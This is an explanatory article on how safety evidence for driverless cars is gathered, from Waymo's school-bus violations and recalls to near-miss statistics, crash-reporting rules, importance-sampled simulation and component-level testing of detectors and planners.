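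On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), five happened after Waymo had assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating on school mornings and afternoons until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it would stop operating at those times and whether it planned to file a recall.

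Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have received the fix yet, so the incidents do not prove that it had failed. That explanation fits an incident on 1 December less well, because every affected car had had the update for two weeks by then. The district's police chief told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025), that a Waymo passed the school bus after it had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district said in a statement to CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), that Waymo had refused to suspend its service during school hours.

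Evidence also suggested that the fault in the recall was not the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the Austin district alone counted 20 by 1 December, so at least eight had another cause, or one that Waymo had not traced. In Atlanta, the school system reported six cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any before 20 August could not have come from the release that Waymo blamed.

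In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. A district official told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. A test with parked buses in an empty lot leaves out much of what makes the situation difficult on a road, including other traffic. It also would not test how Waymo's remote staff respond on a busy morning, unless the company included them.

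### A wrong answer from Michigan

Remote assistance mattered in the best-documented incident, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

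The software had stopped and stayed stopped, as it was supposed to after the November fix. The mistake came from a person the company had assigned to help the car with uncertain cases. From the roadside, this failure looked the same as the earlier ones, so a count of illegal passes could not distinguish them. Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo how it decided whether a car could pass a stopped bus and what role remote assistance played.

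The NTSB gave no probable cause or safety recommendations in its preliminary report in March, and said that all aspects of the Austin incidents were still under investigation. It later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He argued that people should not wait for it before discussing when a company should suspend a service whose cars are known to be breaking traffic law.

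On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

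The Austin figures suggest that the November fix reduced the incidents but did not end them. The district had counted 19 incidents by 20 November and 23 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). That is four in nine weeks, compared with about 1.5 a week before, although the nine weeks included the winter holidays. Most of the Austin incidents up to January therefore came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA's majority must include later incidents or incidents elsewhere, or exclude some of the early ones in Austin.

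Waymo's reply also deserves some weight. At the winter rate, Austin would have had about nine more incidents in the roughly 20 school weeks between the beginning of April and the new inquiry, so having none would be very unlikely. But Waymo referred to citations, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one, as the first known event in September 2025 showed. If the improvement is real, it came about four months after the company declared the original fault repaired.

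The cars are hard to compare with human drivers. After the November update, Waymo said it believed its cars were better than people in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Checking that claim would require knowing how often Waymos and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus and how often each passed one illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters its cars had had.

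"The Waymos were not learning," Pickford, a district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026). He said that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend. Unlike a ticket, which affects one driver, a successful software repair changes the behaviour of every car in the fleet. But until engineers find the right repair, every car may repeat the same mistake.

The repair changed one specific priority, so that the software no longer put clearing the way for other vehicles above staying still for a school bus. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software again because cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Both faults involved choosing the wrong priority, but correcting the choice at school buses had not corrected it at construction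 zones. A separate recall in May concerned cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Hazards that nobody thought to test for

Accident investigation can still find things that no other method would have found. In April 1988, a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. It was 19 years old and had made almost 90,000 flights. Its designers had expected the reinforcing straps to stop any tear in the fuselage, so that only a small flap would open and release the cabin pressure safely. Investigators found that many tiny fatigue cracks along a joint had linked up, and the tear had run past the straps.

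In *"737-Cabriolet"*, Downer (2011) uses this accident to argue that some accidents happen because engineers' theories are wrong in ways they have no good reason to suspect. The designers had tested the fuselage, but the tests relied on the same understanding of how metal cracks as the design did. More careful versions of the same tests would probably have produced the same result. Engineers learned more about ageing aircraft from the accident, and airlines and regulators used that knowledge to change how these aircraft are inspected and maintained.

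There is also statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found that American airlines improved more after accidents and incidents with a variety of causes than after ones with similar causes, and that this effect was stronger for specialist airlines. One possible reason is that mixed causes make it harder to settle for a simple explanation, such as pilot error. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failed launches than after successful ones, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly than those of success.

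These results are encouraging, but Bennett and Snyder (2017) argue in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the statistical method common in such studies can find learning from failure where there was none. The rocket results also come from an industry in which failure is common. Historically, well over one orbital launch in twenty has failed, so a launch organisation can expect to see the effect of a repair within a few dozen launches. The airline study included incidents as well as accidents, which gave the airlines far more cases to learn from than crashes alone.

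The extraordinary reliability of modern airliners is harder to explain, because engineers have few crashes to learn from. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that manufacturers achieved it by changing their designs slowly over decades of heavy use. The world's airlines make more than 30 million flights a year. If most airliners share a hazard that causes a crash once in 10 million flights, it will cause about three crashes a year, and because designs change slowly, the lessons will still apply to the next generation of planes. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this account, because MCAS was new to the 737 and the model's long service history contained no evidence about it.

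Driverless cars have neither advantage yet. Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in an August release and removed it in a November release eleven weeks later. At two million miles a week, the whole fleet drove about 22 million miles between the two releases, probably too few to reveal a fault that kills someone once in 300 million miles.

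## Can near misses and simulated crashes replace real accidents?

A fleet that drives 22 million miles between software releases will rarely kill anyone, but its cars will often brake hard or pass too close to a cyclist. If these milder events predicted deaths reliably, engineers could judge a new release within days. Engineers can also simulate as many crashes as they like. Either substitute is useful only if it has the same causes as real accidents and engineers know how often those causes occur on the road.

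### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known claim that mild events predict severe ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every workplace accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

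Heinrich's estimate was for accidents of the same kind. If 330 people slip on the same icy step, plausibly most will be unhurt, some will be bruised and one will break a hip, and clearing the ice would prevent all of these injuries. The inference from minor accidents to major ones fails if they have different causes. In March 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. An independent review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken declining injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Managers could learn little from a drop in slips and falls about whether a tower would overfill.

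Waymo's record shows that the ratio can also differ between human and robot drivers. Human drivers in its benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for every crash that causes a serious or fatal injury. Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, so at the human ratio, they would have had about ten serious ones. They had three, and chance alone would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. One likely reason is that rear-end crashes, which tend to be milder, make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers'.

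The human ratio overestimated the danger in this case, but it would underestimate the danger of a release that caused fewer gentle bumps but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

### From near misses to a crash rate

Road safety researchers use near misses more carefully, starting by measuring how close each one came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind a stopped lorry and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the car brakes, the time rises, so the lowest value during the encounter shows how close it came. This value does not measure how bad the crash would have been, since being one second from contact is much more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

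Researchers can extrapolate from these measurements to crashes using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the height of rare floods. They choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and record how far below it each near miss fell. If the threshold is extreme enough, then under fairly general conditions the probability of a shortfall greater than *y* is approximately (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the typical size of the shortfalls and ξ sets how quickly the largest ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Contact corresponds to a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds, so researchers fit σ and ξ to the near misses and then set *y* to 1.5 seconds to estimate the probability of a crash.

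The table shows what to expect from 100 near misses if σ is a quarter of a second, for two values of ξ.

| Lowest time to collision | Expected number if ξ = 0 | Expected number if ξ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 seconds | 37 | 35 |
| Below 1 second | 14 | 11 |
| Below 0.75 seconds | 5 | 3 |
| Contact | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A researcher with 100 near misses could hardly tell the two columns apart, even though one implies a crash for every 400 near misses and the other a crash for every 9,500. Collecting more near misses would narrow the range, and they are much easier to collect than crashes. *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) applied the method to vehicles crossing paths at junctions with traffic lights, and found a promising relationship between the method's estimates and the junctions' crash histories.

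Predicting crashes from near misses requires assuming that crashes are simply more extreme near misses, however much data is available. This is reasonable for a planner that leaves too little space between cars, because the same fault will produce many small gaps and occasionally a collision. It is unreasonable for a detector that fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, because the car drives on as if the road were empty instead of braking late. If engineers fit a curve to encounters in which the car detected the hazard and braked, the curve contains almost no information about encounters in which it failed to detect the hazard.

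### How close did a reactor come to melting?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a different method, which relies on knowing which protections could have kept an event from becoming a disaster. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor Program has estimated the probability that each event it examined at a nuclear power plant would have led to core damage, the overheating that can melt a reactor's fuel. The analysts start with a risk model of the plant, mark whatever failed during the event as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed.

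Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the second generator has a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven cooling pump has a 10% chance of failing, and the staff have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

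The calculation is sensitive to common causes. If the first generator failed because of bad fuel from a shared tank, the second might have a 50% chance of failing instead of 5%. The event would then be ten times as serious and count as a significant precursor. Analysts therefore have to determine why a part failed and whether the same cause could make its backup fail.

A near miss can closely resemble the accident that follows. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core survived because they found the problem after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at low power. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant from the same manufacturer. The lesson from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators there in the intervening 18 months, and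 they made the same mistake, which led to part of the core melting.

Engineers could analyse a driverless car in the same way. If the camera detector missed a pedestrian and the radar detector found her, they could ask how likely the radar was to miss her too, which they could not learn from a count of near misses.

### Reports from pilots and carmakers

Regulators can only analyse the events they hear about. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

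This accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots and controllers do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The reports can reveal a confusing chart or procedure before it kills anyone, but they cannot show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people made it without noticing or reporting it.

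The American rules for driverless cars are compulsory but cover a narrower range of events. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

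| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage is smaller, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly | No report |

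The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car that forces two others to collide counts as involved even if it touches neither, but a near miss without any impact is not a crash. The order therefore covered the school-bus incidents in Atlanta and Austin only if there was an impact.

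Some public commenters wanted NHTSA to broaden its crash-reporting order, but in May the regulator kept it as it was (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). NHTSA said that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies, and that the order was meant to give early warning of problems, not to compare technologies. It also declined to collect total mileage, though it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. These decisions make sense if the aim is to find crashes that deserve investigation, but no one can tell from the reports alone whether crashes are becoming less frequent.

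The rules may still change. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In July 2026, the US transport secretary also asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

The order led to a quick investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received that report, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, as quoted in CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

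A car travelling at 6 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs another half a metre to stop. If the Waymo had stopped half a metre sooner, the regulator might not have heard about it, but there would still have been the same questions about how fast the car should drive past a school at drop-off time. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes, and the evidence submitted with the petition was three links to video footage.

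### What companies can leave out

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The order requires them to limit the request to specific confidential information. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely qualify as confidential, because researchers need the written account to understand what happened.

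Tesla's reports show how much a written account of a crash can matter. The public learned from previously confidential accounts that remote operators had been driving in at least two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). One operator had driven up a kerb and into a metal fence. Without the account, a researcher would probably have blamed the software. Tesla has continued to withhold other accounts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in two fatal cases in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. AutoGuide found the accounts redacted in all four September crashes of Cybercabs that had human test drivers.

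These redactions hide information from the public but not from the regulator. A company can also learn of a crash late or not at all. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. NHTSA replied to such concerns that companies must report crashes they learn of from any source, including the media, but this does not cover crashes they never hear about.

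A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars send little, only because it knows about more of its crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers of this and tells them not to treat the reports as statistically representative. The problem is smaller for driverless fleets, which usually have good recording equipment and belong to the company that runs them.

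Even an honest company with excellent equipment will overlook some near misses. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, who then swerves out of its way, a search of the logs for low times to collision will not find the incident, because the car never estimated its distance to the cyclist. The most alarming near misses are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. Engineers can rerun the stored sensor data through a slower, better detector, or compare the camera's detections with the radar's, but they will find only the cyclists that the second system detects.

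### Producing rare crashes on purpose

A simulator avoids some of these problems because the tester knows where every simulated cyclist is. But if simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, the tester will spend nearly all the computing time on ordinary driving. Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation than on the road, then correcting for the difference.

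Suppose that in one of every 100,000 encounters, another driver cuts in sharply ahead of the car, and the car crashes in 2% of these cases and in no others. The true crash rate is then 2 per 10 million encounters. A tester who copied real traffic would need about 500 million simulated encounters to observe 100 crashes.

Suppose she makes half of the simulated encounters sharp cut-ins. Then 10,000 encounters will produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. She weights each crash by the true frequency of its scenario divided by its frequency in the simulation, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The 100 weighted crashes add up to 0.002, and dividing by 10,000 encounters gives 2 per 10 million, the correct rate. She has estimated the same rate with one 50,000th of the simulations.

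If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of scenario *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability of drawing it in the simulation, the estimated crash rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all simulated crashes, divided by the number of simulations. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the simulation can draw every scenario in which the car can crash.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single test, and the tester will probably run only one. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million ordinary encounters, for a reason that nobody suspects. The true rate is now about 12 per 10 million, but there is only a 0.5% chance that the 5,000 ordinary encounters in the simulation include such a crash. The tester will almost always report 2 per 10 million. If such a crash does appear, its large weight will make her estimate more than 100 times too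 high, which offsets the usual underestimate only when averaged over many repetitions.

The choice of dangerous scenarios therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard in heavy traffic, where several vehicles can each make many moves every second. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make these choices. They first used recordings of human driving to find how often people make each manoeuvre. The simulated drivers then learned when to make hostile moves, such as cutting in, through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

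Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because most moments of driving contain nothing dangerous. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by virtual traffic. They report that their method evaluated the car between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving, without biasing the estimate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testing a car 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. If the same speed-up applied, it would take between 110,000 and 11 million miles.

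The test used a real car, so it did not depend on a model of the car's brakes and steering. But virtual cars reflect neither light nor radar, so the testers had to feed these cars into the real car's software. The speed-up therefore applies mainly to dangerous behaviour by other vehicles, and much less to camera failures in low sun.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the underlying problem as the rarity of safety-critical events among a huge number of possible situations. This rarity affects training as well as testing. If one recorded moment in a million is dangerous, a training batch of 1,000 moments has only a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one, so nearly every adjustment to the network comes from ordinary driving. Liu and Feng propose training on more of the rare events, building systems that generalise and reason better, and making dangerous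 situations less common.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on the same approach with test environments that adapt to the car. Stevens (2025), in *The Curse of Rarity (and How Simulators Can Help)*, presents open-source tools from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, including a virtual copy of the site and a program that models traffic behaviour. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes giving learning programs a continuous measure of danger to guide them long before a crash. Like time to collision, this measure helps only if it indicates danger before the kinds of crash that matter.

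### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can be wrong about the car, the sensors, other people or how often things happen. To check some of this, engineers can recreate recorded drives and compare the results, measure braking distances on a track, and compare simulated camera images with real ones. They have much more difficulty checking how a simulated pedestrian reacts a second before being hit, because few recordings exist. Importance sampling selects these situations most often, so it relies on the parts of the simulator that have been tested least.

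Errors in the frequencies carry over into the estimated crash rate. Suppose the one-in-100,000 figure for sharp cut-ins came from ten cut-ins in a million recorded encounters. The true frequency could plausibly be half that or nearly twice as high, and the crash rate would change by the same factor. A billion more simulations would make the estimate look more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only ten recorded cut-ins.

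Simulating real crashes removes some of the guesswork about which situations are dangerous. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, recreated 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid many human mistakes. But the study included only crashes that human drivers had had, so it could not reveal a mistake that no human driver would make, such as moving off beside a school bus to clear the way for it.

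In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for reducing road testing, as part of a project funded by the car parts maker Continental. They distinguish the risk in a single scenario, which a simulator can estimate, from the average risk to society. To estimate the average risk, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs and whether their list of scenarios is complete. Every method they reviewed had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. They did not settle how much road testing a good simulation could save.

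An incomplete list of scenarios is the hardest of these problems to solve with the simulator alone. If the traffic model gives a scenario a probability of zero, the tester will never draw it, and even if she adds it by hand, its weight will be zero. In the example, she had recordings of a million encounters, so by the 3/*N* rule, a scenario that never appeared in them could still occur up to three times per million. If the car always crashed in that scenario, its crash rate could be fifteen times the 2 per 10 million she calculated from the cut-ins.

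## What does testing a part on its own reveal before anyone is harmed?

An engineer can measure a part's margin directly, under conditions she sets, and learn that it is close to failing without a crash, real or simulated. Tests of the whole car can miss this, because the car can keep passing them after a part has lost most of its margin.

### From 21 metres to three

In this illustrative example, a car again approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, but this time its brakes take hold half a second after it detects the pedestrian. The car travels 6.9 metres in that half second. It then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which takes another 13.9²/(2 × 8), or 12.1 metres, so it needs 19 metres to stop.

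Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian dummy at 40 metres by day but only at 22 metres on a wet night, and the test track has enough grip for the car to brake equally hard both times. The car passes both tests because it stops before reaching the dummy, but its margin falls from 21 metres to 3. By day, it could still stop in time from speeds of up to 77 km/h, whereas on the wet night it would hit the dummy if it were travelling at 55 km/h.

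A real wet road usually has less grip too. The table shows the distance the car needs at different speeds and braking rates, with the same half-second delay.

| Speed | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 40 km/h | 13 m | 16 m | 21 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 23 m | 31 m |
| 60 km/h | 26 m | 31 m | 43 m |

The car stops in time in eleven of the twelve cases when the detection distance is 40 metres, but in only seven when it is 22 metres. At 50 km/h, if braking drops from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, a car that would have stopped in time instead collides at about 13 km/h. An engineer who has measured the detector and the brakes separately can calculate these results without driving at a dummy twelve times, as long as the parts behave in the car as they did alone.

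### How a whole car hides a weak part

The whole-car test misses the problem partly because it records only a pass or a fail. If the car stops in time on 20 wet-night runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Suppose the engineer also measures the detection distance on each run, and it averages 22 metres with a standard deviation of one metre. The 19 metres the car needs is then three standard deviations below the average. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one run in 740 will fall short.

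That estimate, like a crash rate extrapolated from near misses, leaves out pedestrians the detector never finds. But the engineer needs only a few measurements to see that the detection distance has fallen from 40 metres to 22.

She could also measure how far from the dummy the car stops, but this helps only if the planner always brakes as hard as it can. A planner designed for comfort might use the 40 metres to brake gently, at about 3 metres per second squared, and stop 3 metres from the dummy. On the wet night it would brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in the same place, so the only sign of the weaker detector would be a rougher stop.

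Other parts can mask a weak one. If the radar detector finds the pedestrian at 35 metres in both tests and the car brakes on the first detection, the camera's shorter range at night makes no difference until the radar misses someone. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency-braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are accurate to within a metre, the median is too, however wrong the third is. A useless camera could therefore go unnoticed in every whole-car test in which the radar and the laser work well.

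Testing a part separately also lets the engineer choose conditions that are rare on the road. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 appears on a wet night, one in 10 wears dark clothes and one in 500 uses a wheelchair. If these are unrelated, about one pedestrian in 100,000 will combine all three, but a tester can stage or render that combination a thousand times.

When a part fails its own test, engineers know which part to repair. A collision in a whole-car test could come from a fault in the detector, tracker, planner or brakes, or in several at once. If the detector misses a person in a stored image, engineers still have to find out why, but they can run the same image through the repaired detector to check whether it now finds the person.

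### Searching where a mistake would matter

A detector tested alone will also make many mistakes that could never cause a crash. Compositional falsification is a method of looking for the ones that could. Falsification means searching for inputs that make a system break a stated requirement, such as never hitting the car ahead. The search is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. The number of possible camera images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits.

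Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduced the search by dividing it between the image classifier and the rest of the car. Their method has three steps:

1. Simulate the car twice without any images, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car is safe with the first but crashes with the second, the classifier's answer matters. The researchers call these conditions the "region of uncertainty".
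2. Search the real classifier for mistakes, using only images that correspond to that region.
3. Put each mistake back into the full simulation to see whether the car crashes.

The researchers tried this on a simulated emergency-braking system approaching a stationary car, at speeds from 0 to 40 mph and starting distances from 0 to 60 metres. The system used radar up to 30 metres and the camera beyond that, so only camera mistakes at longer distances could matter. To search the classifier for mistakes, they varied three features of a desert road scene: the car's distance, its sideways position and the image's brightness. They spread 1,000 test points evenly over the combinations.

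One of the classifiers, AlexNet, often missed cars in the middle of the road but did better with cars in one of the two lanes. The researchers suggested that its training might have included too few pictures of cars in the centre. In the full simulation, missing a car in a dim image led to a crash when the braking car started 40 metres away at 25 mph. When it started 45 metres away at the same speed, a mistake was harmless, and the car stayed more than 7 metres from the obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle to the side in a case that had ended in a crash, AlexNet recognised it, and the system braked in time to avoid it from the same speed and distance.

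The other classifier, Inception-v3, did better overall but missed one car in a cluster of images that it otherwise classified correctly. That car was 4.88 metres away, where the braking system relied on radar, so the mistake had no effect. A tester who looked only at the classifier might have considered this one of its worst errors.

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on a simulated road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. When the researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, they found mistakes clustered in one corner of this range, a pattern the 95% score did not show. Most of the mistakes they tried in the simulator made the car hit the cow.

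These experiments show that the method can find dangerous mistakes, but they don't show how common those mistakes are on real roads. The classifiers in the first experiment had learned to recognise everyday objects and were not trained specifically for driving. Someone also had to choose which three features to vary, so even if the search had found nothing, a classifier could still have failed because of a fourth feature, such as rain on the lens.

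### Dividing the car or the road

Later researchers have tried to estimate how often a system fails instead of only finding examples of failure. Vin and colleagues attach a contract to each part, stating what it guarantees when its inputs meet certain conditions. In their braking example, the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the researchers can prove that the median of the sensor readings is accurate, so they can run all their simulations on narrow vehicles and bad weather. They report that this gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true, so someone has to test those too.

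Testers can also divide a route into sections. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, ran a simulated car 1,000 times on each of four short pieces of road: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They combined the results to predict how the car would do on longer routes, then compared the predictions with 1,000 runs of each complete route. One requirement was that the car must not crawl for more than three time steps in a row. On a straight followed by an intersection, they predicted that the car would meet this requirement 70.7% of the time, and it did so in 67.5% of the full runs.

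Most of the predictions for seven routes and four requirements were similarly close. The researchers single out one exception, which was wrong by nearly 12 percentage points. A car leaves a roundabout at a particular speed and angle, and if few of the separate tests of the next piece of the route began in that state, they are a poor guide to what the car will do there. The researchers corrected for this with importance sampling, but that method can only give more weight to existing runs. The predictions for the crawling requirement were also too optimistic on four of the five fixed-order routes. Chance could explain much of that, but overestimating safety is more dangerous than underestimating it.

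*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) calculates a limit on the probability of error over any sequence of scenarios. It assumes that the perception system's errors depend only on the current conditions and the car's current state. If the system repeatedly missed the same dark coat, that would break the assumption unless the tester had listed dark coats among the conditions.

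### Giving the planner false information

In fault injection, engineers introduce an error on purpose and observe how the system responds. They can damage an image before it reaches the detector, or leave the detector out and give the planner a false list of nearby objects. The second approach tests how well the planner handles bad information, whatever the cause.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct information and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error. Five kinds significantly increased the odds of a collision: missed objects, a blind region, objects at the wrong angle, objects that did not exist, and information that arrived late.

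The sixth was linear drift, in which the reported positions of objects gradually shifted. It significantly reduced the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles, but produced no statistically significant increase in collisions. As in the braking example, the car had lost margin, and a tester who counted only collisions might have concluded that the error was harmless. Drift might cause more collisions in denser traffic or at higher speeds. The experiment cannot show how often a real perception system makes any of these errors, because the researchers chose when to introduce them.

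Engineers can also use fault injection to decide how accurate a detector must be. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose adding larger and larger errors to the planner's information about the car's surroundings until the simulated car becomes unsafe. The detector's errors then have to stay below that level, which would vary with the situation. They suggest that on a highway a detector should rarely miss objects and rarely report ones that aren't there, whereas in a pedestrian zone it may be enough that it rarely misses people. They describe the method but do not test it.

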